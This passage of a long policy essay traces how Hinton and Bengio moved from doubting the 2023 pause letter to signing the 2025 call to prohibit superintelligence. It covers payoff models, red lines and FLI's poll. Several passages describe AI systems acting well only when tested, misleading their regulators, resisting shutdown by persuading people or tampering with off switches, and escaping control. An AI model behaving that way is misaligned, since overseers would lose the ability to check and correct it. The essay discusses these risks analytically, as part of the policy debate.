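| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and loses 1 by racing. Pausing is now better for A in both cases, and for B too, so both pause and get 3 each. A pause by both developers is worth 3 to each of them in both tables, and the penalty changes only whether they can reach it. When Hinton said that China would not stop, or that a company has to match its competitors, he was describing the situation in the first table. That objection is about enforcement and doesn't change the value of a pause.

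A developer that races in secret may escape the penalty, so deterrence depends on verification as well as the penalty's size. In both columns of the first table, a developer gains exactly 1 by racing instead of pausing, so a penalty works if a racer expects to lose more than 1. If inspectors catch only one racer in four, a racer facing a penalty of 2 loses 0.5 on average, and both developers will race. To deter them, inspectors would have to catch more than half of all racers, or the penalty would have to rise above 4. If secret AI research is almost impossible to detect, as Hinton believed, even a very large penalty will not deter it.

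The penalty also has to apply to both developers. Suppose that A is American, B is Chinese, and only the United States punishes racing. B will race, since racing still gains it 1 whatever A does. A will then pause, because it prefers 0 to a loss of 1. A ends up with 0 and B with 4, the worst possible result for the country that passed the law. This example illustrates Hinton's point about China, which is a fair objection to FLI's fallback of a government moratorium if only one government imposes it.

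Hinton did, however, expect China and the United States to cooperate on preventing an AI takeover. He told CNN that everyone would lose if AI took over, as in a nuclear war, so the two countries "should be able to get an agreement". This may be consistent with his insistence that China would never pause, as a change to the example shows. Suppose that racing by either developer creates a danger of takeover that lowers both developers' payoffs by 2, even if one of them has paused. Assume for simplicity that the reduction is still 2 if both race. A lone racer now gets 2 and a lone pauser −2, while two racers get −1 each. A is then better off pausing if B pauses, with 3 instead of 2, and racing if B races, with −1 instead of −2. Each developer will pause if it is confident that the other will, and race if it is not.

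A shared danger can therefore make an agreement possible without any penalty, if each side believes in the danger and can trust the other to stop. In 2023, Hinton thought the danger might lead the two countries to negotiate, but he did not think they could check on each other well enough to pause. He seems to have had in mind cooperation on ways of controlling AI, which each side could share without giving up an advantage.

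A game in which two developers each choose once is a great simplification. Real companies can watch one another for months and resume training if a rival cheats, which makes cooperation easier, but there are more than two of them, which makes it harder. The payoffs are also based on the assumption that both developers would be better off if both paused, and some of Hinton's other remarks give reasons to doubt that.

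### Whether Hinton wanted a pause at all

Hinton's statements in the spring of 2023 are hard to reconcile. He told The New York Times that he did not think researchers should "scale this up more" until they understood whether they could control it. Taken literally, this was a stricter demand than FLI's, because it had no time limit. On 5 May, four days after the newspaper published the interview, he told Bennett and Cuevas that it would be "a big mistake to stop developing this stuff". The same day he wrote on Twitter that the possible benefits were so great that people should continue to develop AI, while putting "comparable resources" into making it safe (Daniel, 2023, *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*). In Wired's *What Really Made Geoffrey Hinton Into an AI Doomer*, he denied ever saying that AI should be stopped now.

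Hinton was giving interviews almost continuously that week and may have spoken loosely in some of them. The tweet is probably the best guide to his considered view, since he wrote it himself to clarify his position. On that reading, he thought stopping would be sensible if the danger of a takeover were the only consideration, but given the benefits of AI, he preferred to continue with far more work on safety. So he objected to a pause partly over enforcement and partly over the benefits people would lose.

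This second objection changes the numbers in the example. If the benefits of AI were so large that two racing developers got 4 each instead of 1, they would be right to race. A penalty of 2 would leave both worse off, whether they paid it or paused to avoid it. Someone who believes this would object to a pause however well it was enforced. But the benefits are a much stronger reason to oppose stopping AI altogether than to oppose FLI's request. A six-month pause would have delayed later benefits by about six months. Doctors could still have used existing AI to read scans, and Hinton himself said that AI was already helping to predict floods.

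Hinton also favored continuing because he thought researchers could learn how to control advanced AI only by building it and doing "lots of little experiments" along the way. He told PBS that anyone who has written a program knows how quickly a test can show that they didn't understand it. He did not think philosophers could work out the dangers in advance, and he expected most of the useful work to come from researchers at the companies. Signatories could reply that nobody yet understood GPT-4, so researchers had plenty to experiment on for six months without a stronger model. That reply seems right for a short pause, but Hinton's objection is more serious for a pause of several years, because some dangers may appear only in systems more capable than the ones researchers are allowed to build.

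Instead of a pause, Hinton wanted AI companies to spend about as much on controlling AI as on developing it. He told PBS that about 99% of the money went into development and 1% into safety, and that the split should be "more like 50-50". The figures were rough illustrations, and he did not explain how to bring about the change. His own argument about competition applies here too, because a company that spends half its money on safety will fall behind one that spends 1%, unless the safety work also improves its products. Outsiders would also struggle to check the split, since the same experiment can make a model both safer and more useful. Hinton's proposal would cost a company less than stopping altogether, and governments could fund some of the research, but it would otherwise need much the same enforcement as a pause.

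Hinton admitted that he had no solution. He repeatedly contrasted AI with climate change, where the remedy is painful but obvious. "You just stop burning carbon," he told Reuters, whereas with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do". He made the same comparison in November, telling Rothman that only political will was missing on climate change and that he had no advice to give about AI. But stopping development would be an equally simple remedy for dangerous AI. Hinton rejected it because nobody would do it, yet countries have not stopped burning carbon either. The comparison works better when applied to substitutes. A country can replace coal with solar power and keep its electricity, but in 2023 nobody knew how to build a smarter-than-human AI that was certain never to try to take control, so avoiding the danger would have meant giving up the benefits too.

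Bengio made almost the same forecast as Hinton, but thought that even a slim hope justified trying. Tegmark later told The Guardian (2023) that technology executives had not paused because they were locked in a "race to the bottom", which was also Hinton's explanation. Hinton and Bengio disagreed about the purpose of an open letter. Hinton judged the letter by whether anyone could do what FLI asked. He told PBS that it might have been useful for publicity, but that a pause "wasn't a sensible thing to ask for". Bengio was willing to ask for something unlikely to start a discussion.

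### Hassabis, LeCun and others who refused

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, shared Hinton's doubts. He later told an interviewer that a six-month moratorium "doesn't help", because the whole world would have to pause, including China, and not only the signatories. He also asked who would have monitored it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not sign either. All three men ran leading laboratories that would have had to stop, so they had an obvious interest in rejecting the letter.

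FLI could answer the point about participation fairly well for 2023. Very few companies could then train anything stronger than GPT-4, so a pause needed only those companies and any others that could catch up within six months to take part. FLI's answer on monitoring was weaker, because no inspectors existed in March 2023 and setting up an inspection body would probably have taken longer than the pause.

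Hassabis also argued that a pause could make things worse. He imagined a ten-year moratorium during which engineers kept improving chips and data centres. When it ended, a talented programmer in a parent's garage might have a home computer as powerful as today's data centres. In 2023, by contrast, there were only a few leading developers, who all knew each other. AI researchers call this problem a hardware overhang, in which computing power builds up while nobody is using it to train larger models, and progress then comes in a sudden jump.

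Hassabis's example is a poor objection to the pause letter, but a more serious one to any halt that lasts for many years. If the computing power a given sum can buy doubles every two years, it will grow by about 19% in six months, which would hardly matter, and 32-fold in ten years. Even then, a home computer would be far weaker than a data centre with thousands of specialised chips, although better training methods could close some of the gap. Governments could reduce the problem by limiting large purchases of chips during the halt, or by lifting the halt in stages.

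Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, also refused to sign, but because he thought FLI was asking for far too little. He wanted governments to shut down the most advanced AI development everywhere. If a country refused, he thought others should be willing to destroy its data centres from the air. He and Hassabis agreed that a short, voluntary pause would achieve little, but they drew opposite conclusions.

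LeCun rejected the letter because he disagreed with its premise, according to Neuron Makers' *The Warning*. Someone had put his name on FLI's list without his permission, and he publicly denied having signed. LeCun was then a leading AI scientist at Meta, and Fast Company Middle East described him as more optimistic about AI than Hinton and Bengio. The three men disagreed about whether human-level AI would be dangerous, though not much about when it might arrive, if Bengio's account to the Senate was right. Hinton thought a pause would be sensible if it were possible, but LeCun saw no danger that would justify one, so he would have had no reason to want a pause even if every country had agreed to it.

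Hassabis, who also refused to sign, disagreed with LeCun. By Hassabis's account, LeCun was sure that there was a safe way to build AI and concluded that people would build it that way. Hassabis agreed that a safe way might exist, and that control might even turn out to be easier than expected, but he said nobody knew yet what the safe way was. He also asked what would stop "half the world building it the wrong way" if LeCun's own team found the safe one.

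## What both men supported between May 2023 and September 2025

Hinton, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had not signed the pause letter, but two months later all four signed the extinction statement, as did Bengio. Over the next two years, Bengio and Hinton endorsed several more texts, including calls for governments to halt or forbid dangerous AI development. In July 2025, however, Hinton still saw no chance of stopping such development.

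### A risk without a remedy

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (30 May 2023) gives the full text of the 22-word extinction statement, which calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*.

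People who signed the pause letter had to accept a demand, a threshold and a timetable, or explain afterwards which parts they rejected. Altman had complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". In *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, Meyer (2023) pointed out that the new letter, a single sentence, is hardly more nuanced but drops the pause. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, kept the statement short because readers can miss the main message of a longer text and "might object to small details". He hoped it would lead others to think about policies.

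Hinton's main objection to the pause letter was that nobody could enforce a pause, but this did not apply to the statement because it did not propose one. Someone who wanted a pause could sign it, and so could an executive who planned to train larger models and spend more on safety. Meyer suspected that the heads of AI companies liked this vagueness because the statement made their technology sound powerful and left them free to do as they wished. The signatures are good evidence that both men took extinction seriously by May 2023, but they don't show what either man wanted governments to do.

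Signing the extinction statement was a bigger step for Bengio than it may seem, because in March he had argued that a remote catastrophe should not take priority over harm to living people. The statement does not directly contradict that view, since it ranks extinction beside other disasters and not above present harms. But the linguist Emily Bender attacked it for drawing attention away from "the real harms" that companies were already doing, a concern Bengio had shared two months before he signed.

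### Bengio's proposals to the Senate

Eight weeks later, on 25 July 2023, Bengio gave a US Senate subcommittee a long list of proposals. He wanted governments to ban particular kinds of AI, and some of these bans would have gone further than the pause letter. He did not ask for a general pause.

Bengio identified four factors that governments could influence: who has access to powerful AI, how well its goals match what people want, how capable it is, and how much it can do in the world. A government could reduce the danger by acting on any of them, for example by licensing the people who work with the most capable systems or restricting what those systems can do on the internet. He wanted a ban on powerful systems when nobody could be confident that their goals matched people's.

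Two of Bengio's proposals would have stopped some development. He wanted criminal law to restrict or prohibit building AI with dangerous capabilities. He also suggested strict requirements or bans on highly advanced AI that might develop goals of its own, "until we have clear evidence of their safety". His example was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Companies already used a form of it to make chatbots follow instructions, so the proposal, read broadly, would have affected the whole industry. Bengio limited it to "highly advanced" AI but did not define the term.

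Such a ban has no fixed length and ends only when somebody produces evidence of safety, so in that respect it is much closer to the 2025 prohibition than to a six-month pause. Bengio quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who wrote that nobody would let a plane take off if experts disagreed this much about whether it would land safely. However, he did not require public support before the ban could end, and he listed the ban as just one of twelve regulatory measures.

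In March Bengio had left open how to deal with countries that refused to stop. He now proposed a worldwide treaty and a UN agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Countries would use trade barriers to press others to meet minimum standards. He thought some people might build dangerous AI regardless, and wanted secure laboratories under international oversight to develop defences against it. Those laboratories would presumably have to work with advanced AI themselves, so he was not proposing that everyone stop.

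### A halt that depends on capabilities

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) set out the first detailed policy that both men supported. It appeared online in October 2023 and in the journal *Science* on 20 May 2024. Its 25 authors, who include Stuart Russell, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, called it a consensus paper. Its wording is therefore probably a compromise and may not be exactly what Hinton or Bengio would have written alone.

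The authors wrote that governments must be prepared to halt the development and deployment of "exceptionally capable future AI systems", such as autonomous ones that could escape human control, "in response to worrying capabilities". The halt would last until "adequate protections are ready". The same sentence listed milder measures, including licences for developers, limits on what AI may do in important social roles, and security strong enough to keep out foreign state hackers.

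Unlike the six-month pause, this halt would have no time limit, and it would start only if a system showed worrying capabilities. The paper asked governments to build the capacity to order a halt, but not to order one yet. It did not say who would decide that the protections were adequate. It also listed capabilities that outside auditors should look for, including a system's ability to copy itself without help, break into computer systems and make pandemic pathogens widely accessible.

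Bengio and colleagues preferred rules of this kind because experts disagree about how fast AI will improve. They wanted policies that "automatically trigger" when AI reaches certain milestones and relax if progress slows. Someone who expects superintelligence in five years and someone who expects it in fifty can then support the same law, since it will place little burden on companies if progress is slow.

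Hinton could sign the paper without giving up his objections to a pause. Halting only the most dangerous systems would preserve most of AI's benefits. Firm evidence of a dangerous capability might also persuade rival governments that they faced the same threat, which would make an agreement easier. But they would still need a way to check each other's compliance. The paper recommended that regulators monitor supercomputers and have the means to broker international agreements, which would help, but it did not explain how one state would inspect another's supercomputers.

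The proposal's weak point is its reliance on tests to trigger government action. Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors admitted that tests can sometimes reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. A system that fails at a task in a test may succeed in a slightly different setting, and an advanced system might behave well only because it is being tested. A government that waits for a bad result could therefore act too late, so they recommended large safety margins. They also wanted developers to make a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, as aircraft makers already do. Requiring a safety case before a company goes ahead would put the burden of proof on the company.

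They also wrote that if researchers could not find a way to make AI safe, "extreme governance measures would be needed" to stop competing companies from cutting corners. They did not name any measures, but obvious candidates would include a prohibition and government control of all advanced AI development.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. By its estimate, only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. Hinton had suggested an even split in 2023, so he had either lowered his demand or accepted a figure that all 25 authors could support.

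### Red lines agreed with Chinese scientists

At the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), Chinese and Western experts write joint statements. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, convened the first meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Bengio signed its statement, but Hinton is not on the list in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Both men signed the next two statements, according to IDAIS's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter on AI safety in China, names both as signatories of the fourth. In September 2025 both signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched during the UN General Assembly.

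| Text | Hinton | Bengio | Main limit on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, October 2023 | Not listed | Signed | Immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a red line |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Signed | Signed | Five specific red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | Signed | Signed | In the longer term, no models that could cause a global catastrophe |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Signed | Signed | Red lines that outsiders can verify |
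| Global Call, September 2025 | Signed | Signed | Red lines for governments to agree by the end of 2026 |

A red line is a limit that no AI system may cross, however useful the system is. The Ditchley signatories wanted governments to be able to quickly shut down any system that crossed one, along with all its copies. Developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators during training that their systems would not cross a red line. Russell said companies that could not show this "cannot build or deploy their systems."

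The signatories at Ditchley did not specify the lines. Five months later, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) supplied five. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself, or create others as capable as itself, without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction
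- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

None of these forbids superintelligence by name. A company could build a superhuman system as long as people approved each step and the system stayed within the limits. But the signatories also wanted developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems would not cross the lines, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. An AI better than every human at biology and chemistry would know how to design terrible weapons, and in 2024 nobody could prove that such a system would never help anyone do so. Applied strictly, the Beijing statement therefore comes close to prohibiting superintelligence until developers can show that it is safe. Hinton signed it 19 months before he signed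 the superintelligence statement.

The Beijing signatories also proposed that countries lose access to global markets unless an international audit found that their laws met a common standard. This is a serious answer to a country that refuses to stop, provided enough large economies take part. It would be much harder to use against the United States or China, because shutting either out of world trade would hurt everyone else too.

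At the Venice meeting in September 2024, the signatories addressed verification, the part of a pause that Hinton had called almost impossible. He joined remotely, according to a New York Times report that Portside republished. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) has a section on research into how states could check claims about AI, including those made by other states. It mentions independent audits, software that records a developer's actions, and mechanisms built into AI chips. The signatories wanted methods that preserve privacy, so that an inspector could, for example, confirm without learning all of a country's secrets that it had declared its large training runs.

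The Venice statement also contains the strongest demand in the series. The signatories wrote that "in the longer term" states should set up an international regime "to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks". They set no date and did not say how to identify such a model in advance. For the near term, they asked developers to make a safety case before deploying any model above a certain level of capability. States could also require independent experts to approve the case before the developer trained the model further.

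At the Shanghai meeting of July 2025, the signatories wrote that some existing AI systems already had the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Earlier statements had mostly placed the danger in the future, as Concordia AI noted. The signatories asked for safety checks by developers, globally verifiable red lines, and research into AI that is safe by design.

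The Global Call of September 2025 urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its organisers gave examples of possible red lines, such as keeping AI away from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but endorsed none in particular and left the choice to governments. As with the extinction statement, the lack of detail made it easier for people with different views to sign. Signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer.

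### Hinton's hope for benevolent AI

On the third day of the Shanghai meeting, the podcast One Decision released *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), an interview in which Hinton sounded far less hopeful about limits on AI. "I don't think there's any chance that we'll stop the development of AI," he said. He added that "the only hope" was to work out how to build a superintelligent AI that was benevolent and did not want to get rid of people.

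Sir Richard Dearlove, a former head of Britain's MI6 and one of Hinton's interviewers, suggested a global disarmament treaty like those of the Cold War. "I don't think we can do that," Hinton answered. He said that nuclear weapons are good only for blowing things up, whereas AI is "mostly very good" and will do wonderful things in health care and education. AI is also much harder to monitor. To know what another country was developing, inspectors would need access to all its servers, and the country would refuse because the inspectors could then see everything.

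In 2023, Hinton had given similar reasons for rejecting a pause, but his worry about monitoring then was that people could do AI research in secret. Now he assumed that inspectors would know where to look but that governments would not let them in. The privacy-preserving checks in the Venice statement, which he had signed ten months earlier, are meant to solve this problem. He did not mention them, perhaps because they were still largely a research project.

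Hinton's argument from usefulness also applies better to AI as a whole than to superintelligence. If a treaty banned only superintelligence, hospitals and schools could keep most of the AI they already had, though they would lose whatever a superintelligence might have discovered for them. Neither Dearlove in his question nor Hinton in his answer distinguished between the two.

Hinton thought some bans could work. He expected the large arms-producing countries to keep developing weapons that choose their own targets, but he hoped they might agree to ban them after seeing them used. Countries had agreed to give up chemical weapons after the First World War if others did the same, and he thought that ban had worked. This precedent offers little reassurance about superintelligence, because countries that could negotiate after a terrible war might not be able to after an AI takeover.

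Hinton reasoned that if nobody could stop superintelligence or keep it weak, its motives would have to be safe. He compared people today to the owner of a cute tiger cub, who had better be sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up, because it will be able to. He didn't think an off switch would help, because a superintelligence could persuade the people in charge of the switch not to use it, or interfere with the mechanism.

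In another interview that year, Hinton told Zhao that "maternal instincts" were the key to preventing an AI takeover. A mother could easily harm her baby, but she doesn't want to. The comparison shows that a weaker being can be safe with a more powerful one, but mothers' instincts evolved over millions of years, and nobody knows how to train anything similar into a neural network.

Hinton told One Decision that programmers can change ordinary software by rewriting a few lines, but an AI based on neural networks learns from data, so people have about as much control over it as over a child. Rewards and punishments help, but he thought it most important to set a good example. AI companies were instead training chatbots on everything they could find on the web, including the diaries of serial killers. He believed that choosing better data would go "a long way", but that making AI reliably benevolent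 would take a great deal of urgent research. Even if the research seemed to succeed, developers would have trouble confirming it because, as Hinton and his co-authors had warned in Science, a system that only pretended to be benevolent might behave well in tests.

Hinton's hope is also hard to combine with a prohibition. He wanted the people with the most resources to build very powerful benevolent AI to control malicious AI built by criminals or hostile states. A ban on superintelligence would delay this protection, and if one country ignored the ban, the others might have nothing strong enough to contain what it built. But a ban would also give researchers time to learn how to make AI benevolent before anyone built a version that was not. Whether the delay or the extra time matters more depends largely on whether countries would obey, and in July 2025 Hinton did not think they would even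 agree to stop.

He was much more confident, as he had been in 2023, that they would cooperate on preventing an AI takeover. He made the same case to officials in China that week, on what was apparently his first visit to the country. Concordia AI quotes him as telling a vice minister that AI "must remain under human control". This sounds different from his position on the podcast, where he had relied on the goodwill of an AI that people might no longer be able to control. However, Concordia AI's account draws on official Chinese summaries, and officials may have selected remarks that matched the Chinese premier's call for human control in a speech he had just given.

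Hinton agreed with the complaint that regulation stifles innovation, and said he did not know what to do about it. Russell had called the same complaint "ridiculous" in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), a press release for the Science paper. Hinton had also seen an appeal from experts achieve little. About ten years earlier, he and others had written to the British defence ministry, asking it to regulate autonomous weapons. As he remembered it, officials spent the first half of their reply saying that such weapons were too far off to worry about, and the second half saying that they might be useful.

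Hinton told the podcast that the big technology companies were pushing politicians in one direction and that the public needed to push them in the other. He said voters had to do the same on climate change before politicians could stand up to the oil companies. Bengio had hoped that the pause letter would get the public involved in much the same way.

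## The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence and why both men signed it

In July 2025 Hinton told One Decision that he saw no chance of stopping the development of AI. Three months later, on 22 October, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released the superintelligence statement, which he and Bengio had signed. These positions are closer than they look, because the statement concerns one kind of AI, which nobody had yet built, and people could sign it without saying how anyone would enforce it.

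### What the signatories called for

The statement makes its demand in one sentence after a short preamble. The signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and set two conditions for lifting it. The first is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably", and the second is "strong public buy-in".

In 2023 FLI had appealed first to the laboratories, which could have agreed among themselves to pause. No company can prohibit its rivals from doing anything, so the 2025 call for a prohibition implies a law or a treaty, though FLI mentioned neither. The prohibition could end, but under FLI's wording governments must not lift it before both conditions hold, and they are not obliged to lift it afterwards. The American senator Bernie Sanders went further in September 2026, when he announced legislation for a permanent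 ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

The signatories want to forbid the development of superintelligence, not only its sale or use. Bengio gave a reason why this matters the same day, in a TIME article with Charlotte Stix. He summarised the article on social media as being about the serious risks of "internal deployment", in which AI companies use their own systems in-house (Bengio, 2025). A ban on selling superintelligence would still let a company build one and run it privately. If the system could escape its makers' control, the danger would begin in the laboratory, before any sale.

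FLI did not say where development begins, and readers interpreted the prohibition very differently. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) described a ban on research that "could lead to" superintelligence, which might cover a university group working on better training methods. The blogger TheZvi, who signed the statement, took it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* to forbid only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating a superintelligence. On that reading, it would affect a handful of companies, and perhaps none of them for years.

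In the preamble, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) separated superintelligence from the rest of AI. It said that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity", but that companies' hopes of building superintelligence within the coming decade had raised worries ranging from people becoming economically obsolete to lost civil liberties, threats to national security and human extinction. FLI tied all these fears to superintelligence, the technology it wanted to prohibit. It had listed a similarly wide range of fears in the pause letter, but many of them, such as propaganda and lost jobs, did not depend on the specific systems it wanted to pause.

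FLI also said the statement was meant to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. This matters when people will act only if they expect others to join them. A politician who privately fears superintelligence may keep quiet if she believes she is alone, and a long list of names could show her that she isn't. The list would do less for two rival developers who would each stop if they trusted the other, because each needs to know what the other is doing, which a list of opinions cannot show.

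### The two lifting conditions

The first condition is strict because scientists would have to agree that superintelligence "will be done" safely, which is a prediction about what developers will do. They might all accept that a safe design exists and still doubt that companies in a hurry would use it. The consensus need only be "broad", so one famous dissenter could not block it, but FLI did not say whose opinions count or how many dissenters would be too many.

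The scientists would also have to agree that developers will build superintelligence controllably. This condition is hard to reconcile with Hinton's hope for an AI with something like a mother's instincts. Such an AI might be safe, but people would not control it, except in the sense that a baby controls its mother. Read strictly, the statement would keep Hinton's preferred kind of superintelligence illegal even if it worked.

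A superintelligence built in California would also affect people in India and Brazil, but FLI did not say whether "public buy-in" required their support, or whether to measure it by a poll, an election or a referendum. A reader commenting on TheZvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. Probably very few have. People usually come to accept a technology by using it or watching their neighbours use it, and nobody could try a superintelligence under a ban on development. Supporters can answer that hardly any other technology has led its own inventors to warn of human extinction.

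The superintelligence statement is less specific than the pause letter, which had an addressee, a threshold, a minimum length for the pause and a fallback in case the companies refused. The statement has no addressee, and it describes what the finished system could do instead of setting a measurable threshold. FLI proposed no inspectors or penalties and set no date for the prohibition to begin. A supporter could have had in mind an act of Congress the next year or a world treaty ten years later.

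### Who signed

Bengio and Hinton were the first two names on FLI's front page, followed by Stuart Russell. The other signatories included people who rarely appear on the same list, such as Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Hardin also names the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, the Pope's AI adviser Paolo Benanti, Prince Harry and Meghan, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

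Chinese scientists also took part. Andrew Yao, who had convened the first of the AI safety dialogues with Bengio, signed the statement. At an event that Sanders later hosted, the Chinese researcher Zeng Yi said that he, the policy scholar Xue Lan and "Max", presumably Max Tegmark, had raised the statement together, according to a transcript in Pekingnology. Their support weakens the complaint that only Westerners wanted to stop, though it does not commit the Chinese government to anything.

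*Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, a newsletter the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published at the end of October, mentions signatories who were researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The list FLI published in May 2023 had contained nobody from OpenAI. The AI executives named in the newsletter were Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang, not the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Those three had all signed the extinction statement, which called for reducing the risk of extinction, but the October statement called for a ban on what their companies were trying to build.

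The number of signatures grew so quickly that reports from the first day differ. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) gave more than 800, The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* more than 1,000, and The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* more than 2,000. By that evening the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced over 15,000. The total had passed 30,000 by 25 October, according to Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), and FLI's October newsletter put it at almost 65,000. FLI's *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025) reported that it reached 120,000 in "just over one month", which means late November. The pause letter had collected fewer than 28,000 in about six weeks.

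These counts are FLI's own, and not everyone signed on its website. One total of 71,390 included 5,000 names from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. A hundred thousand later signatures from the public can show that many people care, but they add little to what the scientists among the first few hundred signatories had already shown about expert opinion.

The coalition was so broad that its members did not all want the same thing. The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If so, nobody could ever meet the first condition, and the ban would be permanent. Johnnie Moore called building such machines immoral and "completely unnecessary", and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also thought them unnecessary. But Bengio spoke of how "to safely advance toward superintelligence". They could all sign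 because the prohibition would start in the same way whether it turned out to be temporary or permanent.

### What FLI's poll found

FLI released a poll alongside the statement. The research firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and weighted the answers to match the national population. The firm described "superhuman AI" in terms close to the statement's, as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it "as quickly as possible".

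The 64% combines two groups. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) found that 30% of all respondents said "never". The other 34% or so would allow superhuman AI once somebody had confirmed that it was safe, which is the view closest to the statement's. The firm classed another 16% as "bought in", meaning that they would let companies develop the technology through normal business processes or as fast as possible. If proof of safety persuaded everyone who was waiting for it, support would rise to about half. It is unclear whether that would count as strong buy-in, but the figures suggest that the second condition might be achievable.

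FLI overstated what the 5% figure showed. In the press release, Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts everyone who was unsure as an opponent. FLI also described the 5% as the supporters of the status quo. But companies in 2025 were developing AI through normal business processes, and about 11% of respondents chose that option for superhuman AI. A fairer figure for those content with the existing approach would be 16%, which is still a small minority.

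Respondents read a description of superhuman AI before giving their opinions. The firm told them that proponents expected "enormous benefits" and critics warned of "extreme risks", which is reasonably balanced. It also told them that many researchers believed AI could go from expert-level to superhuman in months or even weeks, which is more likely to alarm people than to reassure them. The margin of error of plus or minus 2.2 percentage points accounts only for chance differences in who was sampled, not for the effect of such wording.

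Some people also seem to have agreed with whatever policy the firm put to them. Among respondents who worked in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development. Yet heavily regulated development was the most popular approach in the same group, so at least a few of them must have supported both. This is a reason not to lean too hard on FLI's finding that 73% of all adults wanted slow, heavily regulated development, or on the 64% who supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI. (That was a separate question from the one about superhuman AI, and the matching percentages are a coincidence.)

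On one measure, people who knew more about AI were more cautious. Among respondents who scored highest on a test of what AI can already do, 72% were in the "not bought in" group for superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those who scored lowest. But respondents earned points for knowing that AI can deceive people and can act to avoid a shutdown, so someone who had followed the warnings would score well and also be worried. Respondents who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, by contrast, were more common among the enthusiasts.

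Two-thirds of respondents thought that solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and the same share thought that possible extinction was a good reason not to. A commissioned poll on an unfamiliar subject is weak evidence for exact percentages, and FLI encouraged independent researchers to run more polls. Still, the wording alone can't easily explain the gap between 64% and 16%. Polls by other organisations on AI in general had similar results. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University found that 69% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

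### Bengio's reasons

Bengio gave two reasons for signing, which match the two conditions for lifting the prohibition. First, he wrote beside his signature that researchers must work out how to build AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people", BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reported. He meant harm from both malicious users and misalignment, where a system pursues goals that people did not intend. Second, he wanted the public to have "a much stronger say in decisions that will shape our collective future".

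Bengio had already made the democratic argument in 2023, when he hoped the pause letter would start a discussion that included the whole of society. At that time he worried mainly about people misusing AI and treated loss of control as a longer-term risk. By October 2025 he put the scientific argument first, citing misalignment as well as misuse and asking for systems that could not cause harm through either.

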